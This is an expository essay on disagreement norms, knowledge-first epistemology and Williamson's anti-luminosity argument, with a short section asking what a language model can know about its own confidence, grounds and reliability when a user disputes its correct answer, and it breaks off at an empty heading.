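# Disagreement norms without transparency: anti-luminosity, knowledge-first epistemology and language models

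## Disagreement, access to one's grounds, and knowledge-first epistemology

The epistemology of disagreement asks what people should believe when they find that someone else believes otherwise. Most answers are norms, or rules about what a person ought to believe, or may believe, in a given circumstance. Such a rule seems useful only to someone who can tell whether they are in that circumstance, and some philosophers deny that anyone always can. Timothy Williamson argues that there is no interesting condition, not even feeling cold, that we can always know we are in. John Hawthorne and Amia Srinivasan conclude that, whatever rule we adopt for responding to disagreement, we will not always be able to tell whether we are following it. It is less clear what follows for language models, because a model that cannot tell why it gave an answer may have a limit that all thinkers share or a defect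 peculiar to such systems.

Much of the debate about disagreement between people centers on one example. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, David Christensen (2007) imagines five friends at dinner who agree to add a 20% tip and split the cost evenly. All of them can see the total. Two of them (call them Ann and Beth) work out the share in their heads. Ann becomes highly confident that it is 43 dollars, and Beth becomes highly confident that it is 45. The two have divided many bills this way. They usually agree, and when they disagree Beth is right as often as Ann. Tonight neither is especially tired, has had more wine than the other, or feels more or less sure than usual. Christensen thinks it clear that Ann should lower her confidence in 43 and raise her confidence in 45. He also thinks, though he grants that this is less obvious, that she should give the two answers roughly equal chances.

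Ann believes that the share is 43 dollars. Belief in this sense is all or nothing, so she can only believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgment. But she also has a degree of confidence in the claim, or credence, which philosophers often represent as a number from 0 to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) explains. Credence matters because a disagreement can shift someone's confidence without changing what she believes. It also covers disputes in which nobody believes or disbelieves the claim outright, such as the one between Christensen's two weather forecasters, who study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%.

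The case is hard because Beth is Ann's epistemic peer. If Beth were a child just learning arithmetic, Ann could dismiss the disagreement. Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, counts as a peer anyone you think is as good as you at evaluating the claim. Ferrari and Pedersen, in *Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, use a stricter definition, on which peers are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias, and equally familiar with the evidence. But thinking someone as likely as you to be right doesn't settle which of you you would expect to be wrong if you disagreed. Someone who is very sure that global warming is happening may think Taylor just as likely to judge the question correctly, and still be 95% confident that Taylor would be the one in error if Taylor denied it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore reserves the name "conditional peer" for someone you would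 expect to be right as often as you *when the two of you disagree*. Beth's record makes her Ann's conditional peer.

Beth's answer is evidence that either she or Ann has made a mistake, so unlike the figures on the bill, it is partly evidence about Ann's reasoning. Philosophers call evidence about how well one has judged one's other evidence *higher-order evidence*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives an example that involves no second person. A pilot, Aisha, reads her gauges and maps and calculates, correctly, that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices her altitude. Lack of oxygen at that height can impair a pilot's reasoning while leaving her feeling clear-headed, and Aisha knows that pilots up there get such calculations right only half the time. It seems reckless for her to stay as confident as she was, even though her altitude has nothing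 to do with how much fuel is in the tank. Ann is in much the same position, because Beth's answer gives her a reason to doubt her own calculation.

### Four kinds of norm, and what an agent must tell to use them

Conciliationism, which Christensen defends, is the view that disagreement with a peer requires moving towards the peer's opinion. Elga defends its strictest form, the equal weight view, which gives the peer's assessment as much weight as one's own. Ferrari and Pedersen spell out the rule as averaging. If Ann's credence in a claim is x and Beth's is y, both should move to (x + y)/2, so credences of 0.8 and 0.2 would both become 0.5. Elga argues for the equal weight view with the example of two friends who watch a horse race and are equally good at judging finishes. One becomes confident that Horse A won, the other that Horse B did. If the first could reasonably stay 70% confident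 that she was right, she would have gained evidence that she is the better judge merely by disagreeing with her friend and siding with herself, which Elga finds absurd. He also argues that, despite appearances, the view does not require anyone with clever friends on every side of a political question to suspend judgment about it.

To follow a conciliatory norm, Ann has to tell whether Beth is a peer and how confident she herself is. She may also have to tell how she reached her answer. Christensen varies the dinner so that Beth announces a share of 450 dollars, more than the whole bill, and he thinks Ann barely needs to change her view. But on his account Ann must weigh the two explanations of the dispute, her own error and Beth's, independently of her reasoning about the disputed sum, and "that's more than the whole bill" looks like part of that reasoning. His solution is that Ann relies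 on a fact *about* her reasoning, namely that she has made a common-sense check, which goes wrong far less often than mental arithmetic, and she has no reason to think that Beth has made one. So Ann's right to stand firm depends on what she can tell about the kind of thinking behind her belief.

Other philosophers think that one may, at least in some cases, be steadfast, which means keeping one's opinion in the face of disagreement. On the right-reasons view, a person may do so if the shared evidence supports her belief. Christensen gives no total for the bill, so suppose it is 187.50 dollars. With the tip that makes 225, and a fifth of 225 is 45, so Beth may keep her answer and Ann should switch. Thomas Kelly (2006), whose argument Christensen quotes, asks why the fact that the other person misjudged the evidence should not count as a relevant difference between the two. Christensen answers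 that the disagreement is just as much evidence that one has misjudged it oneself. Before dinner, Ann would have said that if they disagreed, neither was more likely to have made the mistake, and she knew then that she would have a convincing calculation in mind. This seems a decisive objection to Ann's trusting 43 on the ground that it strikes her as correct. It is a weaker objection to the claim that Beth, who did add correctly, has the better-supported belief. But Ann can use the right-reasons norm only if she can tell which of them added correctly, and in that case she would have little need for a norm for disagreement.

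On Jennifer Lackey's justificationist view, how a person should respond to disagreement depends on how well justified her confidence was to begin with. Someone with little justified confidence should revise substantially, while someone with a great deal may stand firm if she also has what Lackey calls personal information. *Disagreeing with Confidence*, by Besong, explains this term with Lackey's examples: I may know that I am not exhausted, depressed or suffering side effects from medication, and not know the same of you. Ferrari and Pedersen describe Jen, whose flatmate Joe remarks that Sarah is enjoying her pasta, when Jen can see that Sarah is not in the room. Jen knows that she herself is sober and has good eyesight but doesn't know this about Joe, so she may keep her belief. Besong objects that the view can license dogmatism. In his example, Keith sees a student he knows well, Tom Grabit,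 steal a library book, and stays just as sure of it after a colleague tells him that Tom planned to be thousands of miles away and has an identical twin. Besong thinks Keith should become less sure, even though his initial confidence was well justified and he knows more about his own state of mind than about his colleague's. Whether or not Besong is right about Keith, a person who applies Lackey's norm has to tell how strong her justification was, which is different from how sure she felt.

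Knowledge-based norms are the fourth family. Hawthorne and Srinivasan hold that a person should adopt the other's belief if and only if trusting the other would give her knowledge, keep her own if and only if keeping it would amount to knowledge, and otherwise suspend judgment. With the total at 187.50, Ann does not know that the share is 43, because that is false. If trusting Beth would let her know that it is 45, she ought to adopt Beth's belief. Broncano-Berrocal and Simion (2021), who set out the proposal in full in *Disagreement and epistemic improvement*, raise the practical worry that people in a dispute are often hardly in a position to know which of them has the knowledge.

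### Why access internalists want more, and why externalists do not

Some philosophers think that if Ann cannot tell whether a norm applies to her, that is a reason to reject the norm. Access internalists hold that what justifies a belief must be available to the believer by reflection. (Other internalists tie justification to the believer's mental life without requiring that she can access all of it.) Srinivasan (2015), in *Normativity without Cartesian Privilege*, defines terms that make the access internalist's demand precise. A norm's *triggering condition* is the circumstance in which it requires or permits something. A person is *in a position to know* something if attending carefully to the question would be enough for her to know it. A condition is *transparent* if one is always in a position to know whether one is in it. The condition that one's car is on Main Street is not transparent,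 since the owner may have only a vague memory of parking it there, or a false report that it was stolen. A norm is *lucid* if a competent agent who knows it can always tell which available actions conform to it. Lucid norms need transparent triggering conditions, and conditions of one's own mind seem the most likely to be transparent.

One reason to want lucidity is that a rule for forming beliefs is supposed to guide someone who is deciding what to believe. Jim Pryor, whom Srinivasan quotes, concludes that the rule must therefore mention "circumstances such that the subject can tell whether they obtain". Suppose the rule is that a belief is justified only if a reliable process produced it. Ann has no way of checking the reliability of her mental arithmetic at the dinner table. If the rule is instead that a belief is justified only if it is probable on the believer's evidence, one might suppose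 that Ann can follow it, because she can tell what her evidence is.

The other motive for internalism concerns blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* sets out the argument. If two people are exactly alike internally and form the same beliefs in the same ways, then if one is blameless, so is the other. People who are blameless for their beliefs have not violated any duty about what to believe, and a belief that violates no such duty is justified. So the two people are justified in the same beliefs, even if their environments are very different.

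Externalists, who hold that justification can depend on facts beyond what is internal to the believer, tend to resist the step from blamelessness to duty. Someone who drives too fast because her speedometer is broken has an excellent excuse, but she is still breaking the rule. The right-reasons theorist and the defender of a knowledge-based norm can likewise tell Ann that the norm settles what she ought to believe, and that her inability to tell what that is excuses her if she gets it wrong. An internalist will object that the norm was supposed to help her decide what to believe, which it does not do.

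Examples support both sides of the question of whether a justified belief requires access to one's grounds. Laurence BonJour's Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant with no evidence for or against his having the gift. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Most internalists find his belief unjustified, since from his own perspective it is no better than a hunch. Srinivasan's Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, comes away from a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist, but cannot say what he did to suggest it. He is racist, and she has unconsciously picked up subtle cues. Srinivasan holds that Nour knows this and that her belief is justified. One might accept both verdicts because Nour responded to something she perceived, while Norman's belief came from no source he could recognise. On that view, being unable to state one's grounds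 does not by itself make a belief unjustified.

The internalist faces a further difficulty because moving the triggering condition from the world into the mind helps only if the mind is transparent, which Williamson denies. Bradley (2026) reports in *Internalism without cartesianism privilege* that the idea that we always know our own minds has lost support across contemporary philosophy.

### Putting knowledge first

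Williamson's denial is part of a larger programme, knowledge-first epistemology, which he set out in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). Many twentieth-century philosophers tried to define knowledge as true, justified belief plus some further ingredient, but kept meeting counterexamples. Williamson instead takes knowledge as basic and uses it to explain other things. In *Where Did It Come From?* (2022), he recalls a 1994 talk in New Mexico at which one philosopher said he would give up philosophy if he thought the proposal was right, while a visiting scholar of English literature seemed to wonder why it was controversial.

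He reached it partly by considering what it is to tell things apart. To discriminate two rods in length is to come to know that they differ in length. Rational belief is not enough, because someone may rationally but falsely believe that two equal rods differ, and she has not then discriminated them. If such a basic cognitive achievement has to be understood through knowledge, that is some evidence, though far from proof, that knowledge comes first.

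Three of the programme's theses matter for disagreement. One is that knowledge is a mental state. In *A State of Mind*, Williamson places knowing alongside believing, hoping and fearing as an attitude a person can take to a proposition. Unlike the others, knowing requires the proposition to be true. If Beth knows that the share is 45 and Ann merely believes that it is 43, they are in different kinds of mental state, however similar their calculations feel. Few internalists would count this difference as internal.

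Another thesis is that one's evidence is all and only what one knows, which PhilPapers' *Primitivism about knowledge* abbreviates as "E=K". Suppose that Ann misread the total as 179 dollars. On Williamson's view, that figure was never part of her evidence, because nobody can know a falsehood. She only took it to be evidence, though it is natural to say that her evidence misled her. So a norm requiring her to follow her evidence does not guarantee that she can tell what her evidence is.

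The remaining thesis is that one should believe only what one knows. Faria (2022), in *Gnostic Disagreement Norms*, quotes Williamson's reason: "Mere believing is a kind of botched knowing." On this view, Ann's belief in 43 falls short even if she formed it carefully. Hawthorne and Srinivasan's norm for disagreement looks like a special case of this rule, though Broncano-Berrocal and Simion dispute that it follows so easily.

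None of this by itself settles how much access we have to our own knowledge. John Cook Wilson, professor of logic at Oxford from 1889 to 1915, also treated knowledge as central and refused to define it, but he held that whoever knows something thereby knows that she knows it. Williamson rejects this, and he needs a separate argument to show that someone can know something without knowing that she knows it.

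### A language model and the reply "that is wrong"

A language model can be in Ann's position. A user asks it for a fifth of a $187.50 bill with a 20% tip added, and it answers $45. The user replies, "that is wrong". The answer is correct, but this can help the model choose a response only if something available to it distinguishes this exchange from one in which it had answered $43. The objection is also less informative than Beth's, because it includes no alternative figure, no reasons and no sign of how good the user is at arithmetic.

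The model might lack access to its *confidence*. Suppose its internal processing favours 45 very strongly over any other answer. If the model then writes "I am fairly sure", that sentence is also just output, and it may not match the strength of that preference. If it doesn't, the model could not apply the equal weight view, because averaging two credences requires knowing both, and the model would know neither its own nor the user's.

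The model might instead lack access to the *grounds* of its answer, meaning whatever produced it. The figure could have come from a calculation, from a similar problem in its training text, or from a hint in the user's wording. If the model writes out a worked solution afterwards, that could be a fresh calculation, which would be useful new evidence about the sum but would not explain where 45 came from. People can be in this position too. Christensen imagines two savants who can "just see" whether an eight-digit number is prime, with no awareness of any method. Both are extremely accurate, though not infallible. When they disagree, he thinks each should move towards the other's view, because each knows that the other's record is as good. They can respond sensibly without access to their grounds, but they cannot do what Ann does when Beth says 450, which is to stand firm because she can tell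 that a better kind of reasoning lies behind her answer.

The savants manage because they know their *reliability*, and a model might lack access to that as well. It could get 99 out of 100 such sums right and, like Norman, have no evidence that it does. Outsiders can fill this gap, unlike the other two. Ann learned how good she is at splitting bills from years of dinners where it became clear who was right, not from introspection. A model with no memory of earlier conversations would have to get the same information from its training or from a record in the text it receives, and it would still need some idea of how often this user is right.

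## Williamson's anti-luminosity argument

Williamson calls a condition *luminous* if, whenever one is in it, one is in a position to know that one is in it. A transparent condition is luminous, and one is also always in a position to know when it is absent. Williamson argues that being in pain, feeling cold and seeming to see a computer are not luminous, and neither is having a certain claim as part of one's evidence, which an access internalist is likely to consider luminous. He concentrates on feeling cold because he thinks it is as good a candidate for luminosity as any. Ann can make a mistake in her arithmetic or misjudge Beth without noticing, but if she feels cold, it seems that she only has to pay attention to know it.

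The argument grew out of Williamson's work on telling similar things apart. In a long row of rods arranged by length, nobody may be able to tell any rod from its neighbour by eye, though the first is obviously shorter than the last. As Williamson recalls, his 1992 article "Inexact Knowledge" drew on such limits to argue that one can know something without being in a position to know that one knows it. He later noticed that the same reasoning applied to a very wide range of conditions. Williamson (1996) published the general argument as "Cognitive Homelessness", and it became chapter 4 of *Knowledge and Its Limits*. We are homeless, in his sense, because there is no part of our mental lives in which "everything lies open to view", as Berker puts it in *Luminosity Regained*.

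### The cold morning

Suppose that Ann wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold. Her confidence that she does falls gradually, and by noon she firmly believes that she doesn't. The warming is so slow that she is not aware of any change from one millisecond to the next. Now divide the morning into moments one millisecond apart, numbered from 0 at dawn to *n* at noon. (If dawn is at six o'clock, *n* is 21.6 million.)

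Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, reduces the argument to four claims about this morning:

- LUM: If Ann feels cold at moment *i*, then she knows at moment *i* that she feels cold.
- MAR: If Ann knows at moment *i* that she feels cold, then she feels cold at moment *i* + 1.
- BEG: Ann feels cold at moment 0.
- END: Ann does not feel cold at moment *n*.

LUM applies the supposed luminosity of feeling cold to Ann. Luminosity implies only that if she feels cold, she is in a position to know it. But she is attending to the question as hard as she can, so if she is in a position to know it, she does. According to MAR, a margin-for-error principle, Ann knows that she feels cold only if she is far enough from the boundary that she would still feel cold after another millisecond of warming.

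The four claims cannot all be true:

1. Ann feels cold at moment 0 (BEG).
2. So she knows at moment 0 that she feels cold (line 1 and LUM).
3. So she feels cold at moment 1 (line 2 and MAR).
4. So she knows at moment 1 that she feels cold (line 3 and LUM).
5. So she feels cold at moment 2 (line 4 and MAR).

Each further pair of lines shows that Ann still feels cold one millisecond later. Line 2*n* + 1 is the conclusion that she feels cold at moment *n*, which contradicts END.

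BEG and END are true by the description of the morning, so either LUM or MAR must be false. Williamson keeps MAR. Let *k* be the last moment at which Ann feels cold. If Williamson is right, luminosity fails at *k*. She doesn't feel cold at *k* + 1, so by MAR she does not know at *k* that she feels cold, even though she does feel cold then and is trying as hard as she can to tell.

This argument resembles the sorites, which starts with a bald man, adds the plausible claim that one hair can't make the difference between being bald and not being bald, and concludes that a man with a full head of hair is bald. But as Weatherson (2004) notes in *Luminous Margins*, Williamson points out that MAR, unlike the claim about hair, begins with knowledge and ends only with feeling cold, so one instance doesn't supply the starting point for the next. From Ann's knowledge at moment 0 that she feels cold,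 MAR lets us infer that she feels cold at moment 1, but we need LUM to infer that she knows it. Weatherson fairly adds that a premise can be free of paradox even if we have no reason to believe it.

Another objection is that nobody can decide in a millisecond whether she feels cold. Berker rejects the argument on other grounds, but thinks this objection can be answered. We can keep the number of moments the same and lengthen the gaps between them, so that the warming takes much longer than a morning. We can also have Ann's feeling change in tiny steps, so that it stays constant each time she considers it.

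The derivation works for any condition that can fade so gradually that one can't discriminate each stage from the next, not just feeling cold. Pain can subside from agony to nothing. Someone's eyesight can slowly blur until there no longer seems to be a computer in front of them. Two words that someone uses as synonyms can gradually come to differ in meaning. Williamson also thinks that a belief can pass by small steps from being rational to being irrational. If so, it can be rational for Ann to believe something when she is not in a position to know that believing it is rational. *Anti-luminosity and anti-realism in metaethics* applies a version of the argument to normative properties and concludes that some normative facts in such a series must be unknowable.

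### Why safety alone is not enough

So the argument depends on MAR. Williamson accepts it because he thinks knowledge must be safe from error, meaning that a belief is not knowledge if it could easily have been false. In Srinivasan's version of this requirement, which she calls *belief-safety*, a person knows that a condition obtains only if it obtains in all sufficiently similar cases in which she believes that it does. (A case is a possible situation with a particular person and time picked out.) Suppose that someone looks out of the window and correctly believes that it is raining, but what she sees is a film of rain playing on a screen that a prankster has set up outside. If the rain had just stopped, she would still have believed that it was raining, so she doesn't know that it is. Similarly, in Berker's lottery example, a man decides out of pure pessimism that his ticket is a loser.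 Even if he is right, he doesn't know it, because the balls could easily have bounced differently and he would then have held the same belief falsely.

The wording of belief-safety matters for vague conditions. There may be a stretch of the morning when it is neither true nor false that Ann feels cold. Jonathan Vogel proposes a weaker requirement, on which nearby beliefs must merely not be false. Ann could then know that she feels cold at every moment before the unclear stretch begins. Srinivasan replies with one of Vogel's own examples. An urn holds colour chips, some perfectly red and some borderline. Before seeing which chip comes out, you believe that it will be red, and it happens to be a perfectly red one. Vogel agrees that you did not know it would be red. But the weaker requirement would not explain why, because if a borderline chip had come out, your belief would have been neither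 true nor false.

Williamson offers no independent test of which cases are "sufficiently similar", because he thinks our judgments about similarity depend partly on our judgments about who knows what. Srinivasan accepts that someone determined to save luminosity can therefore deny that neighbouring moments of the morning are similar in the relevant way. But that would be strange to say about two moments a millisecond apart, when Ann's sensations are almost exactly the same.

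Even if we grant belief-safety and similarity, MAR does not follow. Belief-safety rules out only nearby false beliefs, whereas MAR requires what Ann knows to be true a millisecond later, whether or not she still believes it then. Suppose that at *k* + 1 Ann stops feeling cold and also stops believing that she feels cold. Then she never falsely believes during the morning that she feels cold, so belief-safety, as far as the actual morning goes, allows her to know at *k* that she feels cold. If she does know it, MAR is false.

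If whatever a person knows had to be true in all similar cases, regardless of what she believes in them, MAR would follow at once, but we would know very little. Berker imagines looking at a green leaf on a nearby tree. In a very similar case the leaf has fallen, and one is not seeing a green leaf. One can still know in the actual case that one is seeing a green leaf, because in the other case one wouldn't believe it. The blog post *Luminosity Everywhere* (2006) describes the gap in the argument well. Williamson needs cases of knowledge to be surrounded by cases of true belief. Safety only rules out false belief in similar cases, and there is none if belief stops exactly where knowledge does.

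The obvious way to get from belief-safety to MAR is to add that if Ann believes at one moment that she feels cold, she still believes it a millisecond later. But as Berker points out, this really is a sorites premise. Ann believes at dawn that she feels cold, so applying the premise repeatedly implies that she still believes it at noon, when by hypothesis she believes the opposite.

### Srinivasan's repair: dispositions to believe

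Srinivasan closes the gap with a weaker premise. Safety depends on what could easily have happened as well as on what does happen. If Ann stops believing that she feels cold at exactly the right millisecond, that may simply be luck, and she could easily have gone on believing it for a little longer. So the argument needs only the premise that if she believes at moment *i* that she feels cold, there is a sufficiently similar possible case in which she still believes it and her feelings of cold are exactly as they are at *i* + 1. It doesn't require that she actually still believes it at *i* + 1.

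At moment *k*, the last at which Ann feels cold, she either believes that she feels cold or doesn't. If she doesn't believe it, she doesn't know it, since knowledge requires belief. If she does, there is a similar possible case in which her sensations are exactly as they are at *k* + 1 and she believes that she feels cold. Her belief is false in that case, because those sensations are not feelings of cold. By belief-safety, she therefore doesn't know at *k* that she feels cold. The same reasoning applies whenever a moment of feeling cold comes just before a moment of not feeling cold, which is all MAR requires.

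Srinivasan argues that the similar case exists by appealing to a premise about believers like us, which she calls the doxastic disposition premise ("doxastic" means having to do with belief). If someone believes in one condition that she is a certain way, then in any very similar condition she has *some disposition* to believe that she is that way. Suppose you look at a jar of 1,000 marbles without knowing the number, and you believe that it holds a lot of marbles. If you saw a jar of 999 at the same distance and in the same light, you would be disposed to believe the same of it. You might not form the belief, but you would still have the disposition, just as a wine glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile.

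However, someone can be disposed to believe something that they could not easily have believed. Srinivasan herself mentions the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines appear to differ in length. Someone who knows about the illusion may still be disposed to believe that the lines differ, even though they could not easily come to believe it. She regards such cases as unusual and different from Ann's, which seems right, because nothing restrains Ann's disposition as she crosses the boundary.

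Williamson's own defence of MAR relies on our limited powers of discrimination. On Srinivasan's reading, he treats attending to one's sensations as something like looking in the fridge for milk, with our powers of perception limited in both cases. If Ann can't reliably tell a faint feeling of cold from a very similar sensation that isn't one, she can't know that she feels cold. Srinivasan thinks her own premise is a better starting point. A defender of luminosity may deny that these limits apply to our own feelings. Discriminating also differs from classifying. One can hear that French and German sound different without being in a position to know which language is which, and Ann might likewise notice a change in her sensations without knowing whether the new one still counts as cold. Srinivasan reports that she herself always knows that she feels *just this*, but sometimes can't tell, even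 after careful thought, whether it is anger or mere annoyance.

Philosophers still dispute whether the premise is acceptable. Berker, for example, thinks that using it repeatedly leads to absurdity. Larrauri Pertierra (2024), in *Luminosity and Dispositions to Believe*, defends an account that also separates beliefs from the dispositions behind them, and reports Vanrie's (2020) complaint that parts of such accounts lack enough support.

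### The second version: degrees of confidence

The repair assumes that Ann could have the sensations of moment *k* + 1 and still believe that she feels cold. Some philosophers deny this because they think that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold are not separate things. On a simple version of their view, once Ann has considered the question as carefully as she can, she feels cold if and only if she believes that she does. The nearby case of false belief is then impossible, and the first version of the argument fails.

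Srinivasan therefore gives a second version, which develops Williamson's official defence of MAR and replaces belief-safety with *confidence-safety*. This requires that if a person knows, with some degree of confidence, that she is in a condition, then she is in that condition in every sufficiently similar case where her confidence that she is in it is the same or only slightly lower. Being almost sure of a falsehood in a nearby case is then enough to rule out knowledge, even if she doesn't quite believe the falsehood.

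Williamson uses "confidence" to mean the degree to which someone relies on a claim as a premise when deciding what to do, rather than her credence in it. A person with one ticket in a huge lottery may have a very high credence that it will lose, but still reason only from the premise that it will *probably* lose, which is why she doesn't throw it away. Someone believes a claim outright when her reliance on it passes a certain threshold.

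Suppose Ann's threshold is 70%. At *k* her confidence that she feels cold is exactly 70%, so she believes it, and she does feel cold. At *k* + 1 her confidence is a tiny fraction below 70%, so she no longer believes that she feels cold and, as the view requires, she no longer does. She therefore never has a false belief about whether she feels cold. But at *k* + 1 she is almost as confident as before that she feels cold, which is now false, so by confidence-safety she did not know at *k* that she felt cold. The argument also needs a corresponding premise about dispositions: someone with a given level of confidence in one condition has some disposition to have a similar level in any very similar condition. This premise is compatible with a perfect match between feeling cold and believing that one does.

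Srinivasan supports the claim that knowledge requires confidence-safety with a case about Mirra, who is looking at two rows of what appear to be barns. The first row is real and the second, behind it, is fake. Mirra's threshold for belief is 70%. She is 70% confident that the first row is a row of barns and 69% confident that the second is. She reliably believes only what is true, but it seems odd to say she knows that the first row is a row of barns when she is nearly as confident that the fake row is one.

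Another of Srinivasan's examples shows why near-belief might matter. Henrietta watches full glasses drain. She believes that a glass is at least half empty exactly when it is, and her threshold for belief is 80% confidence. Just before the halfway point, her confidence has already reached 79%. If she had to make several independent decisions at that moment, we would expect her to act in some of them as if the glass were already half empty. Srinivasan concludes that when the glass first becomes half empty, Henrietta does not know that it is.

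These examples are less compelling than the one about the film of rain, because the person at the window could easily have believed something false, while Mirra and Henrietta could not. Someone who thinks that Henrietta's beliefs are as reliable as anyone could ask will see no reason to deny that she has knowledge, and several defenders of luminosity argue this way. The second version thus applies to more views of the mind than the first, but it requires a more demanding account of knowledge.

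### An example with a sharp boundary

Srinivasan calls a case *liminal* if a condition only just obtains in it, or only just fails to obtain. Liminal cases don't depend essentially on vague words. To show this, she imagines a condition with a fixed border, which one is in if and only if one is experiencing at least 100 units of some sensation. Let the condition be feeling cold, and suppose that cases within 2 units of each other are similar enough to matter for knowledge. Larrauri Pertierra also represents this margin as a number, *m*, which is 2 here.

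Ann feels cold at 100 units but not at 99, which is within the 2-unit margin. If she could easily have believed at 99 that she felt cold, her belief at 100 is not safe, and she can't know that she feels cold. The same is true at 101, which is also within 2 units of 99. At 102, the warmest case within the margin is at 100, where she still feels cold, so her belief is safe and she can know that she feels cold.

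The same reasoning applies to her knowledge. For Ann to know that she knows she feels cold, she must know that she feels cold in all the similar cases in which she believes that she knows it. At 101 units she doesn't know that she feels cold, and 101 is within the margin of both 102 and 103. So at 102 and 103 she knows that she feels cold without knowing that she knows it. She first knows that she knows at 104. The same holds in reverse on the warm side of the border, as long as Ann is equally disposed to keep believing that she is not cold a little way into the cold side.

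| Units of cold | Does Ann feel cold? | Can she know whether she does? | Can she know that she knows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 or more | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 102 to 103 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100 to 101 | Yes | No | No |
| 98 to 99 | No | No | No |
| 96 to 97 | No | Yes | No |
| 95 or less | No | Yes | Yes |

Even a small margin can take several minutes to cross. If Ann warms at a steady rate from 150 units at six in the morning to 50 at noon, she takes a little over seven minutes to go from 102 to 100. During that time she feels cold but cannot know that she does, however closely she pays attention.

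The figures depend on several assumptions about what Ann believes. The gap at 100 and 101 requires a similar case at 99 in which she believes that she feels cold. If her belief would reliably stop at the border in every similar case, she could know at 100. For knowledge to begin at 102, she must believe at 102 that she feels cold, and on an ordinary basis, so that only the margin could prevent her from knowing. (Safety is only necessary for knowledge, but the figures treat it as sufficient.) The gap at 102 and 103 requires a similar case at 101 in which she believes that she *knows* she feels cold. The table also uses the same 2-unit margin for Ann's belief about her sensation and her belief about her knowledge, though the two margins may differ.

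### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Cook Wilson claimed that whoever knows something knows that she knows it, which philosophers now call the KK principle. The second gap in the example is a counterexample to this principle. Williamson rejects even the weaker claim that whoever knows something is always *in a position* to know that she knows it.

He explains the failure with a relation between situations. One situation is *accessible* from another if, for all one knows in the second, one is in the first. One knows something exactly when it is true in every accessible situation. When Ann is at 103 units, a situation at 101 is accessible, and from 101 a situation at 99 is accessible, but 99 is not accessible from 103. So at 103 she knows that she feels cold, since she does in every accessible situation, but for all she knows she is at 101, where she would not know it. In this model,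 KK holds only if accessibility is transitive, meaning that if a second situation is accessible from a first, and a third from the second, then the third is accessible from the first. Williamson illustrates how such a relation can fail to be transitive with the Poussin painting on the cover of *Knowledge and Its Limits*, in which a woman sees a man and the man sees a corpse, but the woman does not see the corpse.

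The problem also arises for knowledge of the outside world. *Luminosity Everywhere* restates Williamson's argument with numbers. You are looking at a tree that is 666 inches tall, and your eyesight is just good enough for you to know that it is not 357 inches tall. If the tree were 665 inches tall, you would know only that it was not 356 inches tall. The two situations are very similar, but in the second you do not know that the tree is not 357 inches tall. If you would still believe in the second situation that you knew this, then the same belief is unsafe in the first. *Luminosity Everywhere* rejects the argument because you might not have that belief in the second situation. Srinivasan's dispositional premise is meant to fill the same gap in the argument about feeling cold.

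Each further level of knowledge in the example requires another 2 units. Ann knows that she knows that she knows she feels cold only from 106 units up, and at 150 she has exactly 25 levels. However cold she is, there is some level she has not reached. *Iterated Knowledge* calls having every level "omega knowledge", and argues that a fixed margin for error would leave us with almost none of it. The book treats this as a serious problem. It is strange to say "it's raining, but I don't know whether I know that it's raining", and the book explains this by holding that one may assert only what one omega knows. It also argues that someone who may drive home only if she is sober may do so only if she knows that she is sober and, by the same reasoning, only if she knows that she knows it, and so on without end. It suggests, among other remedies, letting the size of the margin vary from case to case.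 Williamson's followers can reply that asserting something or driving home requires only ordinary knowledge, and that the demand for more levels has to stop somewhere.

Someone can reject the cold-morning argument and still deny that we have full access to our own minds. *Anti-luminosity* concludes that the argument fails to show that feeling cold is not luminous, but it also offers a counterexample to KK and a separate refutation of the claim that one always knows whether one feels cold. For anyone who wants a norm that people can always apply, that refutation matters as much as Williamson's result, because people must be able to know that the norm's condition is absent as easily as they can know that it is present.

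### Trivial conditions, clear cases and other kinds of creature

Williamson allows that some conditions escape the argument. A condition that never obtains is trivially luminous, since no one is ever in it without being in a position to know that they are. A condition that always obtains, such as existing, may be luminous too. The argument requires a condition that obtains at the start of the morning but not at the end, and neither kind meets this requirement. The argument also does not apply directly to conditions that always obtain if they ever do, though Williamson sketches another reason to doubt that these are luminous. He calls any luminous conditions "curiosities". They would be of little help to an access internalist, whose rules mention conditions that a person is sometimes in and sometimes not.

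The argument leaves most of our ordinary self-knowledge intact. At dawn Ann is far from the border between feeling cold and not feeling cold, she feels cold in all the similar cases, and she knows that she is freezing. Srinivasan calls feeling cold, like having one's car on Main Street, *contextually transparent*, meaning that in some contexts one can know whether the condition obtains. Williamson denies that this holds in *every* context for any interesting condition. How much that matters in practice depends on how often people are in cases near the border, and the argument by itself provides no estimate of this. Ann's seven minutes came from a margin of 2 units, and a narrower margin would have meant a shorter time.

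Finally, the result depends on what sort of creature Ann is. Srinivasan (2013), in *The Fragile Estate*, describes the issue as largely empirical and traces our lack of luminosity to our "coarse-grained doxastic dispositions", meaning that our tendencies to believe don't change sharply whenever the facts do. Suppose that Henrietta's confidence that the glass is at least half empty stayed at 0% until it was exactly half empty, then jumped to 80%, and that the same would happen in all similar cases. She would have no false belief or false near-belief in nearby cases, so the condition of the glass being at least half empty would be luminous for her. Feeling cold would likewise be luminous for someone whose confidence that she felt cold dropped suddenly the moment she stopped feeling cold.

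Srinivasan doesn't see this as a weakness, because she is asking whether *we* are luminous, and physical systems, as Berker himself notes, rarely change so abruptly. But extending the argument to a new kind of thinker, such as a language model, requires first finding out how that thinker's confidence behaves near a boundary.

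## Defences of luminosity

Defenders of luminosity can accept that Ann warms up slowly over the cold morning, that she ends up hot, and that knowledge has to be safe from error. They usually reject MAR, the premise that if Ann knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later. The best-known objection to MAR starts from the idea that a feeling and the belief that one has it are not separate in the way that rain and a belief about rain are.

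### When feeling and belief cannot come apart

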